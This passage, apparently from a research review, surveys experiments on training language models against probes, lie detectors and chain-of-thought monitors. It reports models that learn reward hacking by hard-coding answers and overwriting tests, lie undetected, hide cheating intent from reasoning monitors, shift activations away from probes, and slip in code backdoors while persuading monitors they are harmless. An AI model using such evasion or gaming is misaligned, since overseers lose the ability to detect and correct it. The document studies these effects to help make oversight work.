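The benefit is also limited to what the developer chose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, a monitor built on the trained model did no better than one built on the control, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.70. When Dingeto removed the heads and trained further, the chosen content became less readable within a few hundred steps. Replacing the activations that carried the readable information hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the model doesn't necessarily use that information. Most of these experiments used a single seed, and the largest model trained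 this way had 160 million parameters.

Dingeto also found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of ordinary further training, even though nothing in that training pushed against them. A linear map and a constant shift, fitted to pairs of activations from the model before and after, restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels, so the information was still there. A frozen probe's failure after training therefore doesn't by itself show that training taught the model to evade it. A researcher needs a comparison run without the probe, as Wehner and Fritz had, to separate evasion from ordinary representation drift.

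Another of Dingeto's experiments trained activations to move closer to their own reconstructions. This removed the readable content at every strength tested, and new probes couldn't recover it. The model still predicted text equally well, so tests of output quality would not have detected the loss.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, described in the previous section, removes chosen directions from the activations during training. It comes from *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* by Casademunt and colleagues (2025). Nanda, a co-author, cites the paper in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* to support his argument that an intervention can keep working if training has an acceptable alternative. He says that this "seems to somewhat work".

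Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The model can fit such training data in at least two ways, by learning the narrow habit alone or by taking on a generally malicious character that includes it. If Nanda is right, blocking the malicious character should push training towards the narrow habit alone.

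*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises results from Drake and Eberstadt (2026). They fine-tuned a model with a low-rank method, which adds a small, restricted set of changes to the weights, and 4.75 percent of its answers showed broad misalignment. Removing a direction for the malicious persona throughout training reduced this to 1.6 percent, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 4.4 percent. When they instead trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction lowered broad misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent.

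Pushing the activations away from the persona during training, instead of removing the direction, raised broad misalignment from about 24 to about 51 percent. This fits the one-weight example in the previous section.

Retaining a narrow bad skill may be too easy a test. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any method that limits how far a model generalises will do well on it. So they used data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, both expected to generalise. One dataset gave reckless advice in French about extreme sports. The aim was a model that answered in French on any subject without becoming misaligned.

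They compared methods across nine such combinations and five model families. Concept ablation did worse on average than the best methods, either suppressing less of the unwanted trait or losing more of the wanted one. Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's direction during training and removes it afterwards, did better. So did the researchers' own method, which attaches frozen weights that already produce the unwanted trait and discards them after training. The confidence intervals were wide, results varied a lot between combinations, and the researchers had an interest in their own method. Still, the ranking makes sense if adding the trait during training leaves the model less to learn, while removing its direction leaves the model to fit the same data some other way.

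Concept ablation also had a limited effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a characteristic way. The researchers tried to prevent these traces at a middle layer by removing the direction of the average shift at each of the first five token positions during training. This modestly weakened the traces, but a substantial part remained in every model. There may have been no easy alternative, because the data taught the same subject that the traces revealed.

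**Longer training.** None of these results shows how long an intervention lasts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this in *BLOCK-EM*, using a related method that penalises features instead of removing them. They compared a normal version of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features at layer 20, then kept 20 that passed a causal test, in which strengthening the feature made the normal model misbehave and reversing the change made the misaligned model behave better.

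They then trained the normal model on the bad advice again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that grows stronger with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's strength in the model under training and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original, given the same text. The penalty is zero unless training makes the feature stronger than it was originally. For features that weaken with misalignment, the two terms swap places. The frozen copy only supplies a reference value here, so the gradient still reaches the trained model's activations.

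After one pass through the data with ordinary training, 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent. A much stronger one reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result when they froze every layer above the twentieth. Misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent with almost no increase in incoherence, so the later layers may have been counteracting the penalty. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six kinds, one setting of the penalty removed 93 percent of the misalignment and lowered the model's performance on the narrow task by about 4 percent.

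When they trained for more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the route it had taken:

- They froze the layers above the penalised one, and the misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on changes in later layers.
- They replaced the layer-20 activations of the misaligned model with those of the original model as it generated each token, and the misalignment disappeared. The signal was therefore already present at that layer.
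- They repeated the search for features and found new ones at layer 20 that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower, though it didn't eliminate it.

They conclude that a similar signal had moved to other directions in the earlier layers. The same thing happened in the three-unit network in the section on learning theory, when c moved from the second unit to the third. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder's features had changed meaning. Their evidence against this is weaker, and consists of earlier research and the fact that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well.

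These experiments support Nanda's claim for short training runs and weaken it for long ones. He compares the strength of an intervention with how much training disfavours the alternative, but the number of training steps also matters. If the malicious character still lowers the loss even slightly, the gradient keeps pushing the model towards it, and further training gives the model more opportunities to represent it outside the penalised features. The task was also demanding, because the model had to keep giving harmful financial advice while behaving well elsewhere. Separating a good skill from an unrelated bad habit may be easier. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features rather than removing them, so their result doesn't show how long the effects of concept ablation would last.

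### Goodfire's plan to filter what each example teaches

Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which set off the criticism in early 2026, proposes intervening one step later, in the update that each training example produces. The company calls this intentional design. A training example usually teaches several things at once, and Goodfire wants developers to see them and choose which ones the model learns.

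Its illustration is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the effects, Goodfire takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it computes

z × (d·g), averaged over the tokens,

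where z is the feature's strength, d is its direction and g is the gradient. Features with large values are those that the example would change most. Besides arithmetic and pirate speech, the list includes encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". Automatically written labels say what each feature means, so a developer who asks for no pirate speech can find the relevant ones. In the longer term, Goodfire imagines a language model that watches every update and follows a written constitution in deciding what the trained model should learn.

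Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to express the same thing. Even with the deletion, learning to talk like a pirate still lowers the loss on pirate text. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid the problem by "not fighting backprop" and that training hasn't got around them so far, but the essay doesn't describe them in detail or give measurements. It lists concept ablation and preventative steering among its inspirations. Preventative steering fits Goodfire's phrase better because it reduces the pressure to learn the unwanted trait. Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which scores text with a frozen copy of the model, doesn't test the proposal to filter gradients.

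Satya Benson objected in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* that the plan looks like another case of the most forbidden technique and would eventually degrade the tools it relies on. A commenter responded to the suggestion that filtering a gradient might be different, saying the difference would matter only if the developer knew every component of the gradient and interpreted all of them correctly. Otherwise, the pressure would move into the components that nobody understands.

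Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised only 20 of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of features, yet this prevented most of the misalignment during one pass through the data. The commenter's condition is therefore too strict, since incomplete knowledge can be enough for a limited amount of training. With longer training, though, the misalignment came back through features outside the penalised set, much as the commenter predicted. A filter on gradients might keep working for longer than a penalty on features, but Goodfire would have to show this with runs long enough for the unwanted trait to return.

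Benson's concern about the tools also applies to the filter. The labels on an autoencoder's features must stay correct as the model changes, and Goodfire lists label drift among the hardest unsolved problems. It suggests keeping some tools out of training so that developers can use them to check the finished model. Developers might guide updates with sparse autoencoders, since that job requires a tool that takes little compute, and save Activation Oracles and automated interpretability agents for a slower examination before release. Goodfire concedes that these tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit how independent the examination could be. Models that researchers trained to evade monitors have also evaded monitors that were not used in that training. Goodfire describes the split between training tools and testing tools as hypothetical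 and says it would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

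## Experiments in which the readout only grades outputs

A readout that only sets a reward or a label can still fail if the model learns wording that the readout scores incorrectly, or if training changes the model's activations as a side effect. Researchers have measured both effects in several tasks. Some models became honest and stayed easy to probe, while others lied in 90% of their answers.

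### Lie detectors in preference labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a cheap way to make human feedback more reliable. People who compare two answers may choose a false one if they can't tell it is false, and having experts check every pair is expensive. In their scheme, experts check a small share of the answers, the developer fits a lie detector to the results, and the experts look at further answers only when the detector flags them.

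Each of the roughly 65,000 examples in their dataset has some background facts, a question about them, a true answer and a false one. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer reports the incident and the false one denies it. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5 percent of the examples. Simulated labellers value an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and choose between two answers with

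P(choose the lie) = e^(value of the lie) / (e^(value of the lie) + e^(value of the truth)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73 percent of the time. The paper gives 5 percent for a detected lie, but its stated values imply about 12 percent.

Cundy and Gleave trained on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the same labels scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The model can therefore discover new kinds of lie during GRPO, whereas DPO uses only the lies already in the dataset.

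With GRPO, how often the model lied depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. The model lied in 8 percent of its answers when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and in 93 percent when the detector caught 57 percent. The threshold was a true positive rate of about 75 percent, below which more than 85 percent of answers were lies. DPO models lied in fewer than 25 percent of answers with any detector of realistic accuracy.

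The labels alone don't explain why GRPO models lied so much. If the detector catches a random 70 percent of lies, a lie gets an average reward of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, while the truth gets 1. Lying at random gets more reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The GRPO models must have learned which kinds of lie the detector misses, as in the earlier example of cheats that share a style. DPO models lied at roughly the rate at which labellers preferred lies, which suggests that the models hadn't learned which lies would be missed.

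Developers can catch more lies by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. In this dataset, the detector caught about 68 percent of lies with one false alarm per 1,000 true answers, and 91 percent with one per 100. A developer who wanted fewer expert checks might choose the higher threshold and end up with a model that lies most of the time.

The KL penalty could prevent this. With the 68 percent detector, a penalty coefficient below 0.05 produced a rate of about 90 percent undetected lies, and raising the coefficient brought the rate towards zero. With the 91 percent detector, the coefficient mattered much less. The penalty helps because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is mostly honest, so it wouldn't help with a model that already lied before this training. When Cundy and Gleave made the penalty very weak, the answers collapsed into a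 template of cautious phrases about "initial reports", which evaded the detector.

All of these results come from one dataset, in which each response is either true or clearly contradicted by the prompt, and nothing rewards an otherwise better answer. A more powerful reward model generally produced more lying at the same detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave therefore don't know how the method would work for larger models. Lies are easier to detect from larger models' activations, but their reward models might need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

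### Evasion in the text

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues put a probe's deception score directly into the reward. Their models write short Python functions and can see the test case used to grade them. Because of a length penalty, the models earn the most reward by hard-coding the answer that the test expects. The researchers varied the weights of the probe penalty and the KL penalty.

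Raising either weight made honest policies more likely. With both high enough, all four models studied wrote honest code and passed the tests as often as models trained without any incentive to cheat. The KL penalty probably works here as it did for the lie detectors. Because the original models rarely hard-code an answer or write a long excuse for doing so, the penalty discourages both.

With weaker penalties, the models often learned to write cheating answers that the probe scored as honest, a behavior Taufeeque and colleagues call an obfuscated policy. Some answers presented hard-coding as a sensible engineering decision. Others put the hard-coded function in the part that the program grades and described the solution as a hack elsewhere in the answer. Others surrounded the cheat with irrelevant text. These answers also got low scores when they were run through the original model, so the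 text was enough to evade the probe without any change in the activations.

When an answer admits the hack, a low deception score is arguably correct, because someone who reads the whole response isn't deceived. But the developer was using deception as a proxy for cheating. By the end of training, obfuscated policies often scored lower than honest ones. A developer who trained several models this way and released the one with the lowest average score could easily pick one that cheats.

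*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, describes a less successful attempt on a harder coding task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming exercises without a chain of thought. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Any code could pass if the answer also defined its own version of the function that runs the tests, because that version replaced the real one. Earlier experiments had encouraged cheating with prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties, but this model found the loophole without such encouragement in all ten training runs that had no monitor.

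Wong and colleagues then subtracted a penalty whenever a probe on the live model flagged an answer. They had fitted the probe to other kinds of data and set its threshold to flag 5 percent of harmless examples. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the finished models solved slightly fewer exercises than the untrained one. Most runs also ended in cheating when the penalty came from a large language model acting as judge.

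To find out whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, they built artificial ones that gave correct labels, except for 10 or 30 percent that were flipped at random. These prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors as it can a real monitor's. With the judge, for example, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labelled test results from 5 to 21 percent. Each habit was only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick accounts for the failure.

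An earlier version of the experiment had much more encouraging results, as a probe penalty eliminated cheating in three shorter runs. But that probe was trained on cheating answers to the same kind of task, and the later probe was not. When the later study used probes trained on cheating answers from its own task, they also suppressed cheating well, so the two versions conflict less than their headline results appear to.

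In an unreviewed course project by Yeung and Ramaswamy, the probe's score was the whole reward for a model with half a billion parameters, which had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 32 percent. The probe had been trained on solutions in which a style with phrases like "step by step" and signs of checking tended to accompany correct arithmetic. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every answer had this style after training, so the style no longer indicated whether an answer was correct.

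Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic checker avoided this failure, because a wrong answer could then receive at most a tenth of the maximum reward. Accuracy was about the same as with the checker alone. Developers usually want to use a probe as a reward because they have no such checker, so this remedy isn't available where they most need it.

### Changes in the activations

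Deception can also become harder to detect from activations even when training doesn't penalize detection. Taufeeque and colleagues applied general deception probes, fitted on non-programming examples, to their coding models before and after reinforcement learning. The probes' AUC for distinguishing cheating answers from honest ones fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At 0.38, a probe ranks the honest answer as more deceptive in 62 percent of pairs. A new probe fitted to hard-coded and honest answers from the same task still separated them perfectly (AUC 1.00).

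The information was therefore still there, but no longer along the general deception direction. Refitting the general probes to the trained model with the old examples didn't solve the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that training had changed how the models represent hard-coding, from something dishonest to something acceptable. In support of this, the share of the models' answers that endorsed hard-coding rose from 10–40 percent to 45–65 percent.

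If that is right, the general probe may still correctly detect what the model represents as deception but miss hard-coding, because the model no longer represents hard-coding as deception. A developer who already suspects hard-coding can fit a new probe to examples of it, but the general probe was supposed to help with misbehaviour that the developer had not thought of.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no extra representation drift when they added the probe penalty to the reward, though models did shift their activations to evade a probe that was part of the loss. Wong and colleagues think a reward penalty is enough to teach such evasion. In their runs with the general probe, its score averaged 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

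A researcher who worked on *The Obfuscation Atlas* later looked for another explanation in the test-overwriting task. On a fixed set of cheating answers, the probe's score fell by 0.17 after training without a probe penalty and by about 0.25 after training with one, so much of the change occurs without the penalty. When the researcher fine-tuned the original model to imitate the cheating answers from the penalised runs, with no reward and no probe, the score fell by 0.27. The proposed explanation is that the penalty favours sneakier cheats, such as a fake test program that prints plausible results, and that learning to write them changes how the model represents cheating.

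Another of Wong and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. They built a probe from the cheating answers in three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the exercises in the same order, there was no drift and the model never took up cheating. In seven runs with the exercises in a new order, the penalty still suppressed cheating, but the probe's score drifted by 0.32, more than with the general probe. A model that rarely cheats has few cheating answers to learn from, so imitation seems an unlikely cause. The cause could still be the feedback described earlier, in which the reward reinforces an accidental change in the activations.

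Other researchers directly rewarded models for writing harmful text that escaped a probe. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, part of the effect remained.

### Rewarding corrections with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire had the best results with a probe as a reward. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, to deal with its own false claims, using about 20,000 questions on subjects like biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web and labeled claims as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels. During training, the reward probes read only a frozen copy of Gemma.

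Goodfire's headline figure is a 58 percent reduction in hallucination, but this describes the trained model together with the probes at the time of use. The probes monitor each answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible retractions or corrections, and the reward probes help choose one. The system then inserts the choice into the answer before the model continues. Of every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

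- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims by itself;
- 35 disappear because inserted corrections make the model more careful in the rest of the answer;
- 13 more are successfully corrected or retracted.

A user who received only the trained weights would therefore see a reduction of about 10 percent. The original model, run with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent without any reinforcement learning. Training improved the full system, but the system could achieve roughly half of the headline reduction without it.

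The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited the reward in the obvious ways. It made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't lower its error count by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9 percent of comparisons, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The reward probes also chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, although Prasad and colleagues checked this in only one run. After training, 85 percent of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false. But the probes caught only 56 percent of false claims, and the model handled 42 percent of those badly.

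These are the developer's own results, and Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and counted the remaining false claims. If training had taught the model to make false claims that Gemini misses, neither the probes nor the evaluation would reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the labels sound. They think the model found it easier to learn to correct mistakes than to fool the probe, and accept that this could change with more training.

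The main practical gain was lower cost. By the paper's estimate, rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini grade the same interventions with web searches would have cost about $344,000.

### Whether honest work was easy and well paid

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if one compares what the models could earn honestly with what they could earn otherwise.

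| Task | Honest route | Other route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false claims | Fix the claim, or retract it if unsure | Fool the probe on a frozen copy, plus checks on legibility and relevance | Fewer false claims; probes still work |
| Answering from given facts | Repeat what the prompt says; worth 1 | An undetected lie; worth 2 | With GRPO, honest only if the detector catches most lies |
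| Short Python functions | Solve a simple problem, with a penalty for length | A shorter, hard-coded answer | Honest under strong probe and KL penalties |
| Harder programming exercises | Solve the exercise, which at first succeeds 20% of the time | Replace the tests, which works every time | Most runs cheat despite a probe penalty |
| Arithmetic puzzles graded by a probe alone | Find the right combination of numbers | Write in the style that the probe prefers | High probe scores, fewer correct answers |

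Goodfire's model could always retract a claim it wasn't sure of, which requires no new knowledge. Prasad and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40, because they expected retracting to be easier to learn. On the harder programming exercises, being honest often meant failing. An honest attempt that compiled earned about 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points on average at the start, while replacing the tests earned 3.5.

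Wong and colleagues tested this directly by mixing in easier exercises, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100 to 60 percent, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs with easier exercises changed little, so the easier exercises probably did more than delay the cheating.

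GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, which helps explain this. Suppose that the model makes 16 attempts at an exercise, one of which replaces the tests, and all 16 compile. If the other 15 fail, the average reward is about 0.7, and the cheat scores 2.8 points above it. If eight honest attempts succeed, the average is about 2.2, and the cheat and the eight honest solutions are each only 1.3 points above it, so the update reinforces all nine.

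A higher reward for the honest answer isn't enough if the model can't find that answer. In Wong and colleagues' medical task, the model learned to agree with a patient who suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Agreeing with the physician's answer earns 1 point, and agreeing with the patient's wrong answer earns 0.5. A model that always agrees with the patient averages about 0.75, so a model that ignored the suggestion would have to be right roughly three times in four to do as well.

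The balance of rewards also affects how heavily a developer can weight the probe's penalty. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, heavier penalties made honesty more likely on simple functions. On the harder exercises, a stronger monitor signal was associated with less cheating but somewhat more drift. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs degenerated, and the model wrote only wrong answers while its activations shifted away from the probe.

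They got better results in the medical task by combining easier questions, a lower threshold for flagging, and screening, which uses the probe to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by about one point. A third task rewarded detailed biographies, and the model learned to invent details. The probe had caught 68 percent of inventions in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. The improved probe method reduced inventions by 9 points, while a stronger language-model judge reduced them by 86. In an earlier version of the abstract, they claimed that better monitors eliminated cheating in both tasks. In the later version, they claim only that some monitors returned it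 to its level before training, and add that no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

### Detectors kept out of training

Developers who follow Kokotajlo's rule need a detector that still works after they have trained against another one. Wong and colleagues took models trained against one judge and tested how well three judges not used in training performed on them. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 34, 33 and 30 percent. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, and the explanations that misled one also misled the rest. Excluding a judge from training therefore doesn't make it an independent test if it reads the same text in the same way as the training judge.

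Cundy and Gleave found that their original lie detector was still somewhat useful. Nearly all the lies from the model trained with the 57 percent detector scored just below the threshold the labellers had used. Many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work on the obfuscated policies in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that scored lower than honest ones.

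Using a probe to screen out answers protected its accuracy on activations better than a penalty did. Wong and colleagues found no drift with screening, although some runs still learned to cheat in wording that the probe had misjudged from the start. Those answers already scored low on the original model, which left little room for a further drop. With language-model judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

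## What chain-of-thought training and developers' practice show

The judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments read a model's submitted code and explanations. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can show a judge that text too. The chain of thought is a good test case because it resembles both an output and a readout. A model produces it the same way as its answer, sampling one token at a time through the same output head, but developers read it mainly for evidence of how the model reached its answer, which is also why they use probes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

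The written reasoning is also part of the computation, because each token becomes an input to later steps. A model that can't work out a long plan in its activations has to write some of it down. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that many of the most dangerous plans would need a lot of step-by-step work, and that current models seem unable to do much of it without writing it down. Training on hard tasks therefore favours reasoning that contains real working, but it doesn't favour activations that a particular probe can read.

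A monitor that reads a model's reasoning sees only text, so it can apply only indirect pressure. If avoiding direct pressure were enough to keep a readout reliable, developers could penalise suspicious reasoning and still trust what they read.

### Penalising reasoning that a monitor flags

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how they trained a language model on coding tasks while a monitor searched its chain of thought for reward hacks, such as making the unit tests pass without writing the function they test. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. Training on the chain of thought therefore made it worse evidence of hacking, although no gradient passed through the monitor.

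The setup made evasion fairly easy. The monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. They acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. Josh Levy, a commenter on the work, pointed out that the model had to hide only its intention, not the hack itself. If the monitor had seen both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising them.

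An Anthropic experiment gives Levy some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip subtle backdoors, which are hidden security weaknesses, into code while evading different monitors:

- Against a monitor that saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise sophisticated backdoors.
- Against a monitor that also read the reasoning, it used the reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless.
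- Against both monitors together, it couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read it.

The last result concerns one model from early 2025, and more capable models may have better control over what they write.

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict when such training does harm. They split the reward into one term for the output and one for the reasoning, and asked whether the two conflict. If a model can most easily pass the tests by cheating, a penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the reward for passing, and the model can satisfy both by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. A reward for clear prose may not conflict with the output reward. In their experiments, conflicting terms made the reasoning less useful to a monitor, as predicted, though such terms were also hard to optimise.

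Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction. He thinks rewarding only good reasoning is fairly safe but won't produce the most capable models. He thinks rewarding only results produces plenty of cheating, but the developer can see it in the chain of thought. He wants developers not to mix the two approaches.

### How grading answers changes the reasoning

A developer who keeps graders away from the reasoning still trains it. Let c stand for the chain of thought and a for the answer. The model writes the whole response with probability π(c) × π(a | c), so if the reward R depends only on the answer, the policy gradient is

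E[R(a) × (∇log π(c) + ∇log π(a | c))].

The ∇log π(c) term makes a chain of thought more likely if it led to an answer that received a high reward. Models learn to reason usefully this way, but the same term favours any style of reasoning that tends to precede answers the grader scores highly.

Suppose a model cheats on every attempt at a task and mentions the cheat in half of its chains of thought. Its answer mentions the cheat 40 percent of the time when the chain of thought does, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A grader reads only the answer and gives 0 if it mentions a cheat and 1 if it doesn't. The average score is then 0.6 when the chain of thought mentions the cheat and 0.9 when it doesn't. Under the simplified update rule from the example with 32 rollouts, the model still cheats on every attempt after ten rounds, but the share of its chains of thought that mention the cheat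 falls from 50 to about 5 percent, even though the grader never reads them.

A habit of leaving problems out of answers could also carry over to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. The 2025 paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reported spillover of this general kind. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* also treats it as an observed effect, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

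This weakens Zvi Mowshowitz's rule that developers should train only on a model's output. The rule removes an obvious source of pressure on the reasoning by limiting what graders read, but training can still change the reasoning. Developers therefore still have to measure whether it remains informative.

Imitation training shapes a model's reasoning without any grader. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, one copy of a model reasons about written safety rules in its prompt, and another learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without those rules in its prompt. A judge then scores answers during reinforcement learning, and in the original version this judge doesn't see the reasoning. But the imitation stage has already trained the model on each token of the first copy's reasoning.

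*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this probably fine, since imitation gives a model little freedom to learn to hide things. A commenter was less confident. They had seen versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, from before its safety training, and reported that the reasoning lacked the extreme repetition of stray words that appeared later, but granted that this didn't prove imitation had caused the change.

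### Whether probes are safer to train on

According to a July 2026 defence of probe rewards, developers should be more willing to train on probes than on reasoning monitors. A developer can hold out probes fitted to other data or other layers, and can fit new ones after training. But if training against a reasoning monitor moves a computation from the text into the activations, every other monitor that reads the text will miss it too. Human auditors also read reasoning directly but could never read raw activations, so a probe penalty doesn't spoil anything they relied on.

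Held-out probes aren't always enough. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the general deception probes failed after training, and only a probe refitted to the known misbehaviour still worked.

Probe penalties also change what a model writes. Defenders of these penalties reply that the excuses and distractions seen so far are easy to spot by reading the chain of thought. They may be right, but the developer is then using the chain of thought as the held-out monitor, and so can't also train on it or let it deteriorate.

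If a tool stays reliable whenever developers train on something sufficiently different, they could also train on the reasoning and keep the probes for testing. The choice would then depend on which tool is more valuable to keep. Nanda considers the chain of thought easy to read and clearly useful, and he doubts the value of most current tools for reading internals. His view favours protecting the reasoning, but it also gives developers little reason to rely on held-out probes as the final check. Little research has measured how often probes and reasoning monitors fail on the same cases.

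*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes a cost of training on either kind of monitor. Imagine that a company's training method produces an aligned model with 60 percent probability, a weak schemer that the monitor catches with 30 percent, and a strong schemer that it misses with 10 percent. If training against the monitor only filters out the weak schemers, the other two probabilities grow in proportion:

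P(strong schemer after training) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 14 percent.

The chance of an aligned model rises to about 86 percent, but the chance of the worst outcome also rises. Without this training, the company would have caught the weak schemers and could have declined to release them. The essay concludes from this simple model, which treats training as a filter, that developers concerned with extreme risks should almost never train against such a monitor. It then adds a coefficient for how training generalises, because the hope is that training does more than remove the models the monitor catches.

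### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought while it trains reasoning models. In May 2026, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally broken this policy in some training runs for released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. A new automated system had found the error. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning (monitorability), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

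Redwood Research, a safety organisation outside OpenAI, reviewed a draft of this disclosure. OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the graders access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

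Redwood Research illustrates the remaining concern with a hypothetical case. Graders that saw the reasoning scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader penalized it only there, the penalty would affect about one rollout in 67,000 (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Over a very long training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, while its monitorability score stayed the same.

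The reviewer estimated that there was perhaps a 3 percent chance that the accident had suppressed this sort of evidence. To narrow that estimate, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is commercially sensitive. In OpenAI's experiments, comparable or larger amounts of pressure failed to change several properties of the reasoning. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the properties tested, but thought that rare admissions of bad motives might respond differently.

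OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to the post. The reviewer still wrote that the evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. The reviewer independently checked OpenAI's reasoning, but no outsiders measured the models.

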